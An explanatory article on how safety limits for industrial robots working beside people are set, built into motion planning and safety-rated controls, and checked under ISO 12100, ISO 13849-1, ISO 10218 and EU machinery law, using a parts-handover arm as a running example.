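# Safety limits on robots that work near people: how they are set, built into planning and checked

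## What a safety bound is and where it sits in a robot

Industrial robots have traditionally worked behind fences, which protect people by keeping them away, regardless of how fast the arm moves or how hard it could hit. When a person and a moving robot share a space, the protection has to come from limits on the robot's motion. A safety bound is a limit on distance, speed, force, energy or the probability of harm that the robot's motion must satisfy.

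Suppose an arm passes parts to a worker across a bench. Its moving parts weigh 20 kg and it carries 2 kg. Its safety system takes 0.15 s to react to a signal, and the arm then brakes at 2.5 m/s². The worker reaches into the arm's space to take each part, so a fence down the middle of the bench would block the handover.

### From a task to a turning motor

Several layers of software and electronics turn an instruction such as "give the worker the next part" into motor movement. The task planner decides which part to fetch and whether to hand it over now or wait until the worker has finished with the last one. The motion planner turns that decision into a trajectory, which gives the position of every joint at each moment. The controller makes the motors follow the trajectory by comparing the measured joint positions with the planned ones many times a second and correcting the difference. Many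 factory arms have little planning software because they step through positions that a programmer taught them in advance.

A safety-rated layer runs beside this chain. Its makers have built and assessed it to a stated reliability under a standard for safety controls. It compares a measured quantity, such as the speed of a joint, with a stored limit and stops the robot when the measurement exceeds that limit, but it does not choose tasks or plan paths. A protective stop is an automatic stop of this kind, after which work can resume. Texas Instruments (2022), which sells chips for these safety systems, divides a typical one into sensors, a logic subsystem, the software that runs on it, and actuators.

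Manufacturers commonly duplicate the safety logic. Hyundai Robotics' *Safety Functions*, a page of the company's robot manual, describes a duplicated system that monitors its own safety devices. If either of the two switches in the safety circuit trips, the system cuts power to the motors and the brakes. A typical robot brake needs current to stay open, so it closes when it loses power. Texas Instruments describes several ways to arrange the two channels. Each can have its own microcontroller next to the main processor, or the designer can integrate one or both into the main processors. In every arrangement, the safety function has to keep working after a single fault. "Separate" safety logic can therefore share a processor with the ordinary software, but a failure in that software or in one safety channel must not disable the stop.

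### A limit in the planner and a limit in the safety layer

An engineer can cap the speed of the bench arm by adding a constraint to the motion planner, so that every trajectory it produces stays below the cap, or by entering the cap in the safety layer's configuration. *Configurable Safety Functions*, from the manual of the Danish arm maker Universal Robots, describes settings such as a range of allowed positions for each joint, a maximum joint speed, planes that confine the tool or the elbow, and limits on how the tool may tilt.

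The two caps look the same in normal operation, and the difference shows when something breaks. A software update may swap metres for millimetres in one parameter, a bit may flip in the memory that holds the trajectory, or the controller may overshoot a trajectory that was itself slow enough. If the cap depends on where the worker is, the camera may freeze and leave the planner using an old position. In any of these cases, the constraint can hold in the planner's calculation while the real arm moves too fast. Nobody has worked out how often this happens in an ordinary planner, and no second channel catches it.

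A certified guarantee needs a stated probability of failure and a predefined response to faults and exceeded limits. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* gives the probability of dangerous failure for its safety functions as below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or less than one in 600 years of continuous running. It also gives their reliability grade as performance level d, the second highest of five. The manufacturer designs the arm to stop and its drives to lose power when the arm exceeds a limit or the system detects a fault in itself. An ordinary planner has no stated failure probability or predefined fallback of this kind, however good its trajectories are.

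The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes the main standards for robot safety, makes the same distinction in its guidance. A draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine safety, explains that ISO 13849-1, the standard for the reliability of safety controls, applies only to the safety-related part of a control system (ISO, 2025). Parts counters and some proximity sensors fall outside it. By that reasoning, an ordinary motion planner does too.

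If the risk assessment relies on a speed cap to protect the worker, whatever enforces the cap performs a safety function, which is a control function whose failure could raise the risk of injury, and it must meet the standard. An engineer could in principle build a planner that meets it. But planners are large programs that change often, so it is usually far easier to leave the planner uncertified and put a certified speed monitor beside it, since the monitor is small and hardly changes.

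Planner limits are still useful because an arm whose planner doesn't account for the safety-rated cap will keep reaching it, and each time the arm stops and the worker waits. A planner that stays a little below the cap avoids most of those stops.

The safety-rated limit has gaps of its own, and the certificate makes them easy to overlook:

- It holds the arm to whatever number someone typed in. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* includes a warning that settings other than those the risk assessment calls for can leave hazards in place.
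- It may not cover the tool. Universal Robots excludes the end effector, the gripper or other tool at the end of the arm, from what its safety system protects and monitors. A gripper could drop the 2 kg part with every safety function in perfect order.
- Positions and speeds count relative to the robot's base. If the arm rides on a moving rail, the worker may meet the sum of two speeds. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, an article on the 2025 robot standards, reports that manufacturers now have to tell integrators how to make the cap apply to the combined motion, and calls this a "head scratcher". An integrator is the firm or person who combines robot, tool, sensors and task into a working installation.
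- External devices bring their own failures. When a light curtain triggers the stop, the failure probability of the curtain adds to that of the robot.

### Harm, hazard, risk, and the words for checking

The current edition of ISO 12100 (ISO, 2010) defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health" and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. On the bench, the moving arm is a hazard and a crushed finger is a harm. Slowing the arm mostly lowers the severity, and holding it back while the worker's hands are in the way lowers the probability, but neither removes the hazard.

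The standard does not cover damage to property, so a limit that keeps the arm from scraping the bench is not a safety bound in this sense, even if the same planner code handles both the bench and the worker.

These definitions look settled, even though the standard that contains them is being revised. The second draft of the new edition kept the wording of all three. That draft and the first both failed in voting. *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells risk-assessment software, reported in August 2026 that a third draft was out for comment and that the 2010 edition still applied.

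A requirement is a condition that the installation must meet, stated so that someone can check it. For example, "The arm shall stand still before the worker's hand can reach it" can be checked once someone has settled how fast a hand moves, whereas "The arm shall be safe" is too vague to check.

Verification means checking that the system meets its specification. For the bench arm, this includes measuring whether the safety system reacts within 0.15 s and whether the arm brakes at 2.5 m/s² with 2 kg in the gripper. Validation means checking that the specification suits how the system is actually used. Suppose the specification assumes that the worker always stands in front of the bench, but the worker walks round the end several times a shift to clear jams. The installation would then fail validation even if the arm passed every measurement.

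### Sharing a space under ISO 10218-2

ISO 10218-2, which ISO (2025) reissued in February 2025, contains the rules for finished industrial robot installations. The new edition includes most of ISO/TS 15066, an older specification for robots that share space with people. IBF Solutions lists three types of collaboration that were carried over from it.

In hand-guided control (HGC), the arm moves only as the worker steers it by hand, usually through a grip near the tool.

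In speed and separation monitoring (SSM), sensors measure the distance between the robot and the person, and the robot slows or stops as that distance shrinks. It must stop before the person can reach it.

In power and force limiting (PFL), the robot may touch the person while it is moving. Its design and controls keep the force, pressure or energy of the contact below set limits.

An installation can combine them. The bench arm might rely on separation while it swings a part over from the far side, and on limited force during the last few centimetres of the handover.

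The robot industry has long sold light, rounded arms with force limiting as "collaborative robots", or cobots. In the new edition, ISO instead uses "collaborative application" for an installation in which a person and a moving robot may share the same space during some tasks. It avoids both "collaborative robot" and "collaborative operation" because, ISO reasons, only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative.

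The standard defines a robot as the arm with its control and the means to program it. A robot system also includes the gripper and its sensors, and a robot application adds the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding machinery. The companion standard for the robot alone, ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025), treats the robot as "partly completed machinery", so nobody can judge from the robot alone what it will do to a person's hand.

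ISO's examples of payloads show how much is missing at that stage. A small payload can be harmful, such as a hot metal bolt, and a large one can be harmless, such as a box of paper tissues. A worker who is handed the tissues by the bench arm may feel only a gentle touch, but the bolt would burn the worker whatever force limit the arm has.

The safety functions that let people share a workspace with a robot can sit in the robot, in a separate protective device, or partly in each. A heavy conventional arm with a good scanner monitoring the area around it can be part of a collaborative application, while an arm sold as a cobot may not be fit for one if its tool is a blade.

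### General, group and machine-specific standards

ISO sorts its machine safety standards into three types. Type A covers basic concepts and design principles for all machinery, and ISO 12100 is the type-A standard relevant to robots. Type B covers one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard across many machines. B1 standards deal with aspects such as safety distances, and B2 standards deal with safeguards such as two-hand controls. ISO 13849-1, on safety controls, is type B. Type C covers one machine or group of machines in detail and includes both parts of ISO 10218.

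Where a type-C standard departs from a type-A or type-B standard, the type-C provision takes precedence for machines built to it, because a team of experts who know the machine have already assessed its typical risks. In an annex to the draft of ISO 12100, ISO repeats guidance from an earlier technical report on how a designer should use type-C standards. The designer looks for a type-C standard, then checks that its scope fits the machine and whether it covers every significant hazard. For the hazards it covers, the designer can apply its measures without estimating each risk again. Any other hazards need a full risk assessment under ISO 12100, with type-B standards to help.

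A type-C standard can leave many hazards uncovered. If the designer mounts the bench arm on a wheeled platform, ISO 10218-2 does not cover the hazards of driving, so the designer goes back to the general standard for those. If the arm moves into a kitchen, the type-C standard no longer applies, because the ISO 10218 series assumes a workplace that keeps the public out and admits only working adults. The series excludes medical robots, service robots the public can access and consumer products.

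### The bounds the bench arm will need

Even this simple handover calls for several kinds of bound, and they depend on different facts.

| Kind of bound | What it limits on the bench | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | Where the arm may go, for instance never to the height of the worker's face | Layout of the bench, posture of the worker |
| Distance | How near the worker may come while the arm still moves | Reaction time, braking, how fast people walk and reach |
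| Speed | How fast the arm may travel, perhaps with a lower cap near the worker | The distance available, or the contact that the worker could tolerate |
| Force | How hard the arm may strike or press | The 20 kg and 2 kg masses, speed, shape of gripper and part, body region |
| Probability | How likely a breach of another bound may be | Errors in predicting the worker, failures of the safety functions |

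Zone and speed limits closely match functions on Universal Robots' list, so the integrator can set them directly in the safety layer. A distance bound also needs a sensor that detects the worker, and that sensor must be safety-rated if the worker's protection depends on it.

The probability row mixes two quantities. One is the rate at which safety hardware fails dangerously, which engineers state per hour of operation. The other is the chance that the worker's hand goes somewhere the software did not predict, which usually concerns a single motion or a short stretch of time. The prediction normally runs in the planner, on the uncertified side, so a very low failure rate in the safety hardware gives no information about how often the prediction is wrong.

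## From a hazard to a required safety function

The bench arm needs several kinds of limit, and an integrator uses a risk assessment to determine which of them a worker's safety will depend on and how reliable the stop that enforces each one has to be. The arm's data sheet does not specify either. ISO 12100 contains the general procedure, and ISO 13849-1 contains the step that turns a risk into a reliability grade.

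### The ISO 12100 loop

The assessor first defines the limits of the machine, which ISO's draft revision groups into use, space, time and other limits. For the bench, the use limits might be trained adults, parts of up to 2 kg and one worker at a time. The space limits include the arm's reach and the room the worker needs, and the time limits include the life of the brakes. If the assessor doesn't record that the worker walks round the bench to clear jams, the rest of the assessment will leave out the risk of doing so.

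Next, the assessor lists the tasks people do with the machine over its whole life, including setup, cleaning and repair, and looks for hazards in each one. The search covers normal work, machine faults and foreseeable misuse. For example, a worker who sees a part slipping will probably grab for it, even against instructions. In SICK's *Risk Assessment and Risk Reduction for Machinery* (2025), a white paper from the German sensor maker, the assessor repeats the process for each combination of task and hazard. The moving arm is a single hazard, but it poses a different risk to a worker taking a part from it than to a technician leaning over it to change a hose.

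For each pair, the assessor estimates how severe and how probable the harm is, and decides whether the risk is low enough. If it isn't, the designer tries three kinds of measure in a fixed order. Changes to the design come first, such as a lighter arm or a gripper without sharp edges. Guards and protective devices come second, and warnings and training deal with whatever risk remains. The assessor then repeats the assessment, because a measure can create a new hazard. For example, a scanner that makes the arm brake hard may shake the part out of the gripper.

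Most safety functions come from the second step. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020) describes a spot-welding cell at a UK company where an operator and a robot arm share a workbench. After the hazard analysis, the cell got a range finder and a light barrier, which trigger an emergency stop if someone approaches the welder or enters the workbench while the robot or the welder is active.

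### Two ways to search for hazards

ISO 12100 gives little help with finding the hazards of a robot that interacts with people. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) criticises the standard's procedures as too generic for robot systems. Several researchers have therefore adapted more systematic methods.

HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, comes from the process industries. A team takes a quantity such as flow, combines it with a guide word such as "more" or "reverse", and works out what would happen if the flow deviated in that way. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, replaced quantities such as flow and temperature with elements of diagrams in UML, a standard notation for describing software and systems. The analyst writes down the conditions that must hold before, during and after each use of the robot,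 and applies the guide words to each condition.

One of Guiochet's robots is a motorised walker that helps frail patients stand up. A precondition for standing up is that the robot is in front of the patient. The guide word "no" gives a patient who tries to stand while the robot is out of position, strains and falls. The task has nine conditions, so six guide words produce 54 deviations to consider. A row for the bench arm might look like this:

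| Condition | Guide word | Deviation | Effect | Possible cause | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker holds the part before the gripper opens | Early | The software checks for a grip too soon | A 2 kg part falls on the worker's foot | A light touch on the part registers as a grip | Open only after a steady pull |

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the accidents to avoid and models the system as control loops. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) describes a loop in which a controller sends control actions to a process, choosing them with a model of the process's state. Feedback keeps the model up to date. The analyst looks for cases where giving a control action, omitting it, giving it too early or too late, or applying it for the wrong length of time would be unsafe. The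 analyst then traces how flawed feedback or a wrong model could lead to each case.

A person can be the controller. On the bench, the worker controls when to reach in, and the feedback is seeing that the arm is still. The worker's model is that the arm has stopped for them. But the arm may have paused only because the task planner is waiting for the next part, and it may start again just as the worker's hand arrives, even though nothing has broken. The analyst would derive from this loop the constraint that the arm must not start from any pause while the worker is too close.

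In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found such hazards when they analysed a two-armed robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. They combined STPA with a HAZOP-like method for computer-based systems. Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misread system states, so an assessor who asked only how each component might break would have missed them.

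There is little evidence on which method finds more hazards. On the walker, HAZOP-UML found every hazard that an earlier workshop of a safety analyst and robotics experts had listed, and some new ones, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff in an emergency. That is a single comparison, and Guiochet's own laboratory had trained the analyst. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with two older, failure-focused methods on safety-critical software rather than robots. Participants using STPA scored 12% higher on effectiveness than those using failure mode and effects analysis and 21% higher than those using fault trees, but took on average 22 and 28 minutes longer, respectively.

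The analyst also affects the results. Guiochet applied HAZOP-UML to two mobile robot arms for factories, with a different analyst for each. The first analyst found a meaningful interpretation for 768 of 1,694 deviations (45%), and the second for 152 of 2,520 (6%). Yet the second analyst listed more hazards, 28 compared with 21. The robots and diagrams also differed, so judgement alone doesn't explain the gap. Guiochet accepts that no single technique finds every hazard. HAZOP-UML also leaves out ordinary machine hazards such as electrocution, and its diagrams do not represent conditions such as poor light.

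### The risk graph

Once a hazard needs a safety function, the assessor has to decide how reliable that function must be. The risk graph in ISO 13849-1 gives this required performance level (PLr) from three choices, which SICK's *Determination of Required Performance Level (PLr)* defines as follows. Severity is S1 for a slight, normally reversible injury and S2 for a serious, normally irreversible injury or death. Exposure is F1 if it is seldom or short and F2 if it is frequent or long. Avoidability is P1 if the person can avoid the harm under specific conditions and P2 if they can hardly avoid it.

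| | F1, P1 | F1, P2 | F2, P1 | F2, P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | a | b | b | c |
| S2 | c | d | d | e |

The bench arm could crush fingers against the bench, which makes it S2, and the worker reaches in for every part, which makes it F2. The third choice is harder, and DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists five factors that the standard's current edition provides for it. Any one of three can justify P2 alone: the hazard arises too fast, the person has no room to escape, or they can't perceive the danger. The other two, unskilled users and complicated operation, count only alongside other unfavourable factors.

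An assessor who thinks the arm moves too fast for the worker to avoid will choose P2 and get level e, while one who thinks the worker can see it coming and pull back will choose P1 and get level d. If the hazardous event is unlikely, the assessor may lower the result by one level, but must justify and document the decision. The 2023 edition no longer explains how to estimate that likelihood.

### How far assessors agree

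Critics object that such a grade reflects the assessor as much as the machine. Malm, Venho-Ahonen and colleagues (2015), in *From risks to requirements*, tested this by giving 17 assessors the same nine hazards from one robot cell. Two experts had rated the hazards separately. In two of the nine cases, an operator entered the cell to inspect a part in the robot's grip, and there the answers covered the whole scale:

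| Hazard | a | b | c | d | e | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A part of about 2 kg falls from the gripper onto the operator | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | e |
| The robot hits the operator or makes them fall | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | d |
| Power returns while an operator is in the cell | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 1 | c |

The assessors agreed much more closely on the third hazard, which did not involve working with the robot, but most rated it above the experts' level. Across the seven hazards for which the experts gave a level, 32 of 117 ratings matched the experts' level exactly and 82 came within one level.

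Some of the disagreement comes from the study's set-up. The assessors spent little time on each case and usually had no standards available. More of them matched the experts when the description of a hazard was easier to read. A team that can visit the cell and argue about it might do better. But Malm and colleagues supplied the hazards, while a real assessor also has to find them.

Avoidability looks like the weakest of the three choices. The assessors also rated every hazard by the method in IEC 62061, another standard for safety controls. Their average ratings under the two methods correlated at 0.90 for severity and 0.92 for exposure, but only at 0.43 for avoidability. The 2023 edition addresses this weakness with more detailed factors, though the experiment predates them.

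The choice of risk-estimation tool also affects the estimate. IRSST, a Quebec institute for research on workplace safety, compared 31 tools for machine risks and classed 9 as giving low estimates, 8 intermediate and 14 high. Tools with two parameters could do as well as tools with four, so adding parameters does not necessarily improve a tool.

The reply in an ISO technical report on risk assessment, quoted by Malm and colleagues, is that "risk assessments are not scientific exercises" and that the effort is better spent on reducing risk. That is sensible when any reasonable rating would lead to the same guard, but less convincing when the rating determines how much engineering goes into a stop. In a survey by Malm and colleagues, engineers estimated the extra cost of raising a control system from level c to level d at about 80% on average, though their answers varied widely. A rating that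 is too low leaves the worker with a less reliable stop. So the objection holds for a quick rating by one person, especially where people work directly with the robot.

### Default levels for robots

For industrial robots, ISO has taken much of this decision away from the individual assessor. Annex C of ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), contains performance requirements for safety functions, and Annex E gives an example of how to determine a required level. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the designer can use the default level for a function from the Annex C table or justify a different one through a fuller risk assessment, which means more paperwork. IBF Solutions calls the table informative, but the standard's contents list marks Annex C as normative, meaning that it is part of the requirements.

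The earlier edition required level d with a two-channel design for almost all safety functions. The defaults now vary by function. A protective stop needs level d, as does the function that limits the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. An emergency stop needs only level c. The lower level makes sense because an emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger and presses the button, so it should never be the main protection.

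The integrator of the bench arm can therefore choose between d and e by using the default of d for the protective stop. This relies on the judgement of a committee that had typical installations in mind, so an unusual tool or task is still a reason to do the longer assessment.

### What a performance level demands

Each level corresponds to a range of PFHd, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 shortens the abbreviation to PFH and replaces "average probability" with "average frequency", without any technical change.

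| Level | PFHd | Average running time per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ up to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ up to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | more than 1,140 years |

Assessors who chose a and e for the same hazard thus accepted failure rates that differ by at least a factor of 100. The failure rate for a level applies to the whole chain from sensor to motor. If the bench arm's safety system had the rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ that Universal Robots gives for its arms, and the scanner had 3 × 10⁻⁷, the total would be 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is within level d.

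A low figure isn't enough, because it describes only parts that wear out or break at random. The standard also sorts designs into five categories by how they behave when a fault occurs. Categories B and 1 have a single channel without self-testing, so they cannot reach level d however good their components are. Category 1 also requires well-tried components. Category 2 adds automatic tests, which must either run at least 100 times as often as the function is needed, or run when it is needed and still prevent the hazard. In category 3, a single fault must not disable the safety function, which in practice means two channels. In category 4, a build-up of undetected faults must not disable it either.

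Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself. Category 2 needs at least 60%, and the calculation for category 4 assumes 99%. The coverage a designer can claim depends on how often the test actually runs. DGUV notes that, for some kinds of monitoring, a designer can claim 99% only if the test runs at least once a month, and can claim no coverage if it runs less than once a year.

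Two channels do not help if one event, such as a voltage surge, might disable both. Designers therefore have to show measures against such common-cause failures, such as shielding or surge protection. Systematic faults are mistakes in the specification, design or software, so every copy of the product has them from the first day. Component failure rates do not account for these faults. To counter them, the standard requires reviews, tests and a functional safety plan that assigns responsibility for each activity.

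### The bench arm's stop, written out

Many systematic faults begin in the specification of the safety requirements. Malm and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Chambers and colleagues that traced 40% of the faults behind incidents with programmable electronics to this specification. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 therefore lists in detail what the specification of a safety function must include, and designers must review the specification before they start on the design. Annex D of ISO 10218-2 covers the same kind of information for robots.

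For the bench, suppose that the arm swings parts over at up to 1 m/s and relies on separation until it enters a small handover zone, where force limiting takes over. The specification of the stop could read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Separation stop |
| Trigger | The scanner detects a person closer than the separation distance while the arm is outside the handover zone |
| Limit | The separation distance, calculated under Annex L of ISO 10218-2 |
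| Response | The arm brakes to a standstill, and the safety system monitors that it stays there |
| Response time | At most 0.55 s from the scanner's signal to standstill |
| Required level | PL d |
| Active | In automatic mode, including every pause |
| Expected demand | About once a minute |
| Priority | Overrides the task program and any other motion command |
| Response to a fault | The arm stops and stays stopped until a technician has cleared the fault |
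| Loss of power | The brakes close |
| Restart | After the person has moved out of range, or after a manual reset if someone could stand where the scanner cannot see them |

The response time is 0.15 s for the safety system to react plus 0.4 s for the arm to brake from 1 m/s at 2.5 m/s². The integrator has to add the scanner's detection time to this when calculating the distance. The words "including every pause" come from the STPA loop, in which the worker mistook a waiting arm for a stopped one.

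The entry on when the function is active needs particular care. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) reports that an automated search of a robot cell model found 22 sequences of human actions that led to an unsafe state within ten events. In one, a worker starts the robot in an override mode that disables the safety stop, fetches a part from storage, and places it on the table while the robot is running. Under the 2023 edition, selecting a mode is itself a safety function if it switches other safety functions on or off. By the same reasoning, the signal that the bench arm has entered the handover zone also needs a safety rating, because it turns off the separation stop.

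Designers must also reduce the temptation to defeat a safety function. If the bench arm stops every time the worker shifts their weight, someone will eventually look for a way to disable the scanner.

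## Who sets the limits and who answers for them

The numbers in the bench arm's stop specification come from several people. The robot's maker determined the reaction time of 0.15 s, a standards committee chose level d as the default, and the integrator decided that the arm may swing parts over at 1 m/s. If the arm hits the worker, investigators will want to know who chose each number and whether that person was free to choose differently.

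### The committee behind the robot standard

An ISO technical committee, ISO/TC 299, prepared ISO 10218-2 together with a committee of CEN, the European Committee for Standardization. Any national standards body interested in the subject has the right to a seat on the ISO committee. NSAI, the Irish standards body, says in its 2025 annual report on robotics that its robotics committee writes no Irish standards of its own. The committee contributes to the ISO drafts, and the finished texts become European standards, which NSAI then adopts.

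The companies that have to meet the requirements of ISO 10218 have a large part in writing them. The 2025 revision took nearly eight years, and the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a North American trade association, helped to lead it. A3's president credited "hundreds of global experts", according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). The convenor of the working group, Roberta Nelson Shea, is also global technical compliance officer at the robot maker Universal Robots, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). It would be hard to write such a standard without robot makers, because they employ many of the people who know how robots fail. A convenor can't set a limit alone, because the national bodies vote on the drafts.

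The revision also gave robot makers more to do. Machine Design reports that the 2011 edition of Part 1, which covers robot makers, required only a few safety functions, while the new edition requires more than 20 and no manufacturer yet meets all of them. An integrator who buys a newer arm will have fewer functions to build, but somebody still has to choose the settings for each function.

### Who picks each number

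An integrator who claims conformity with a standard must follow its normative annexes but may replace the guidance in its informative ones. In the last column of the table, "binding" means only that an integrator must follow the provision to claim conformity. Whether the law requires conformity is a separate question.

| Number | Who picks it | Where it appears | Binding under the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
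| Human approach speed | ISO committees | ISO 13855, on the positioning of safeguards, and Annex L of ISO 10218-2 | Yes |
| Reaction time | Makers of the robot and the sensor, through their designs; the integrator adds the times up | Product manuals | The integrator must count it, but no fixed value applies |
| Stopping time | The robot maker, through the design; the integrator, through the load and speed | Robot manual and the integrator's measurements | As for reaction time |
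| Intrusion margin (how far a hand can get in before the sensor notices) | ISO committees give the rule; the integrator's choice of sensor gives the value | ISO 13855 and Annex L | Yes |
| Force limits | The integrator, usually from the committee's figures | Annex M of ISO 10218-2 | The figures are not |
| Required performance level | The committee, unless the integrator justifies another level | Annex C of ISO 10218-2 | Yes, with that exception |
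| Speed and zone settings | The integrator | Risk assessment and safety configuration | They must satisfy the other rows |
| A planner's tolerated risk | Whoever develops or configures the planner | Software settings | No standard appears to set it |

In ISO (2025), Annex L, on separation distance, is normative, while Annex M, on contact limits, is informative. An integrator who lets a worker come closer than Annex L allows can no longer claim conformity, but one who permits harder contact than Annex M suggests may still be able to, given good reasons. Contact limits are still not optional, because the main text has a clause on power and force limiting and another on verifying biomechanical limits. The annexes probably differ in status because separation distance follows from speeds and times that anyone can measure, whereas contact limits depend on studies of pain, which are harder to generalise.

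The last row of the table seems to show a real gap. ISO 10218-2 has annexes on the reliability of safety functions, on distances and on contact, but none of its headings concerns the probability that a planner wrongly predicts where a person will move. Suppose the bench arm's planner is set to allow a 1% chance, on each swing, that the worker's hand will enter the arm's path. At one swing a minute, that permits an average of 4.8 entries in an eight-hour shift. If the safety-rated stop works, each entry delays the work by a few seconds, and choosing 1% is a decision about productivity. Without such a stop, the same setting would help determine how often the arm hits someone, so the developer would be making a safety decision that no committee has made.

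The integrator has most of the remaining discretion and chooses the speeds, the zones, the contact limits and any departure from a default performance level. Integrators may choose differently from one another, since assessors in the experiment by Malm and colleagues disagreed widely over reliability grades. Formulas probably make separation distances more consistent.

### Robot classes I and II

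The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 divides robots into two classes, and the class determines which functional safety requirements the maker has to meet. Jacek Taczała, a product manager at the robot maker Mitsubishi Electric, lists these boundaries:

| | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | up to 10 kg | above 10 kg |
| Maximum force | up to 50 N | above 50 N |
| Maximum speed | up to 250 mm/s | above 250 mm/s |

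The equipment maker IDEC adds that the mass and force limits apply to each manipulator separately, so a robot with two 8 kg arms could still be in Class I. IDEC puts most industrial robots in Class II, which has the stricter requirements. A light arm that moves faster than 250 mm/s doesn't fit either column of Taczała's table, but it most plausibly belongs in Class II, since Class I is meant for robots that can do little harm. The bench arm is in Class II however slowly the integrator runs it, because its moving parts weigh 20 kg.

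A maker has an interest in having its robot placed in the lower class, so how it measures the robot's force matters. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists a test method for the maximum force of Class I robots among the main changes in the new edition.

The class describes the robot without its tool, so an integrator who buys a Class I robot still has to do the full risk assessment, although the assessed risk may well be lower.

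### The manufacturer in EU law

European machinery law places most duties on the manufacturer, but the manufacturer of the finished installation is often not the firm that made the robot. The 2006 Machinery Directive applies until 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it.

A firm that sells a bare robot arm, which counts as partly completed machinery, issues a declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions. The integrator who turns that arm into a working bench and markets it is the manufacturer of the complete machine. The integrator must ensure that the risk assessment is done, sign the EU declaration of conformity and affix the CE mark. By drawing up the declaration of conformity, the integrator takes responsibility for the installation's legal compliance.

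An employer who builds the bench for its own use is also its manufacturer, as is anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to it. A modification is substantial if the original manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require new guards or protective devices that involve changes to the safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength.

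Suppose the employer raises the arm's speed from 1 m/s to 1.5 m/s to make more parts per hour. Braking then takes 0.6 s instead of 0.4 s, and the braking distance grows from 0.2 m to 0.45 m. If the employer has to add a second scanner and rework the safety controls to include it, the employer becomes the manufacturer and has to assess the changed installation. If the existing scanner can be set to cover a larger area, the change may fall outside the definition, even though a mistake in the new settings would be just as dangerous.

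A separate requirement covers part of this gap. The manufacturer has to establish the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment, and the control system must not let operators change settings in ways that could create a hazardous situation. "Operator" here includes anyone who installs, adjusts or maintains the machine. The same rule applies to settings the machine generates itself, including while it is learning. So although ISO 10218-2 gives no fixed speed for the bench arm, EU law requires the control system to prevent dangerous changes to the integrator's chosen speed of 1 m/s once the arm is in use.

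The manufacturer must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years and show it to the authorities on request. This can include source code if the authorities need it to check compliance. A manufacturer with reason to believe that a machine does not comply with the rules must correct, withdraw or recall it. Member states set the penalties, which may be criminal for serious infringements. They may also make their own rules to protect workers who use machines, so the employer has duties even when someone else made the machine.

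### How a voluntary standard gets legal force

The Machinery Regulation contains few numbers that would help the integrator of the bench arm. For example, it requires protective devices to prevent people from reaching moving parts, but gives no approach speed from which to calculate a distance. Harmonised standards fill in such details. When the EU publishes a reference to one in its Official Journal, a machine that conforms to the standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

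An integrator may use a different method, but then has to show that the result meets the law without the presumption of conformity that comes from following the standard. This gives small firms a strong reason to follow the standard, so a voluntary document can set most of the numerical limits in practice. The presumption doesn't cover hazards that the standard leaves out. ISO 10218-2, for example, leaves out the driving of a mobile platform.

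A standard can be listed long after it is published. IBF Solutions reports that the references to the European versions of both parts of ISO 10218 appeared in the Official Journal on 7 September 2026, about 19 months after ISO published the new editions. A legal dispute had temporarily halted the listing of international standards. For a time, CEN stated on its website that it expected no listing for the two parts. IBF Solutions points out that readers could take this to mean the two parts had failed their assessment.

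The September listing is for the old directive, which ends on 20 January 2027. An integrator who puts a new installation on the market after that date should check whether the EU has also listed the standards for the Regulation.

### When an outside assessor has to be involved

Most integrators assess their own installations. The Regulation requires an independent assessor, called a notified body, only for certain categories of product, and ordinary industrial robots are not among them. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories for which third-party assessment is compulsory. Most, such as vehicle lifts, are unrelated to robots, but two concern machine learning. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. The other is machinery with such systems built in, for which the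 assessor has to examine only those systems.

A second list includes devices that detect people, such as the bench's scanner, and logic units for safety functions. Makers may assess these products themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they too need a notified body. The *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from an expert group on machinery, confirm this reading and add that a product certified under the old directive may need only a supplementary certificate, limited to cybersecurity, AI safety or both.

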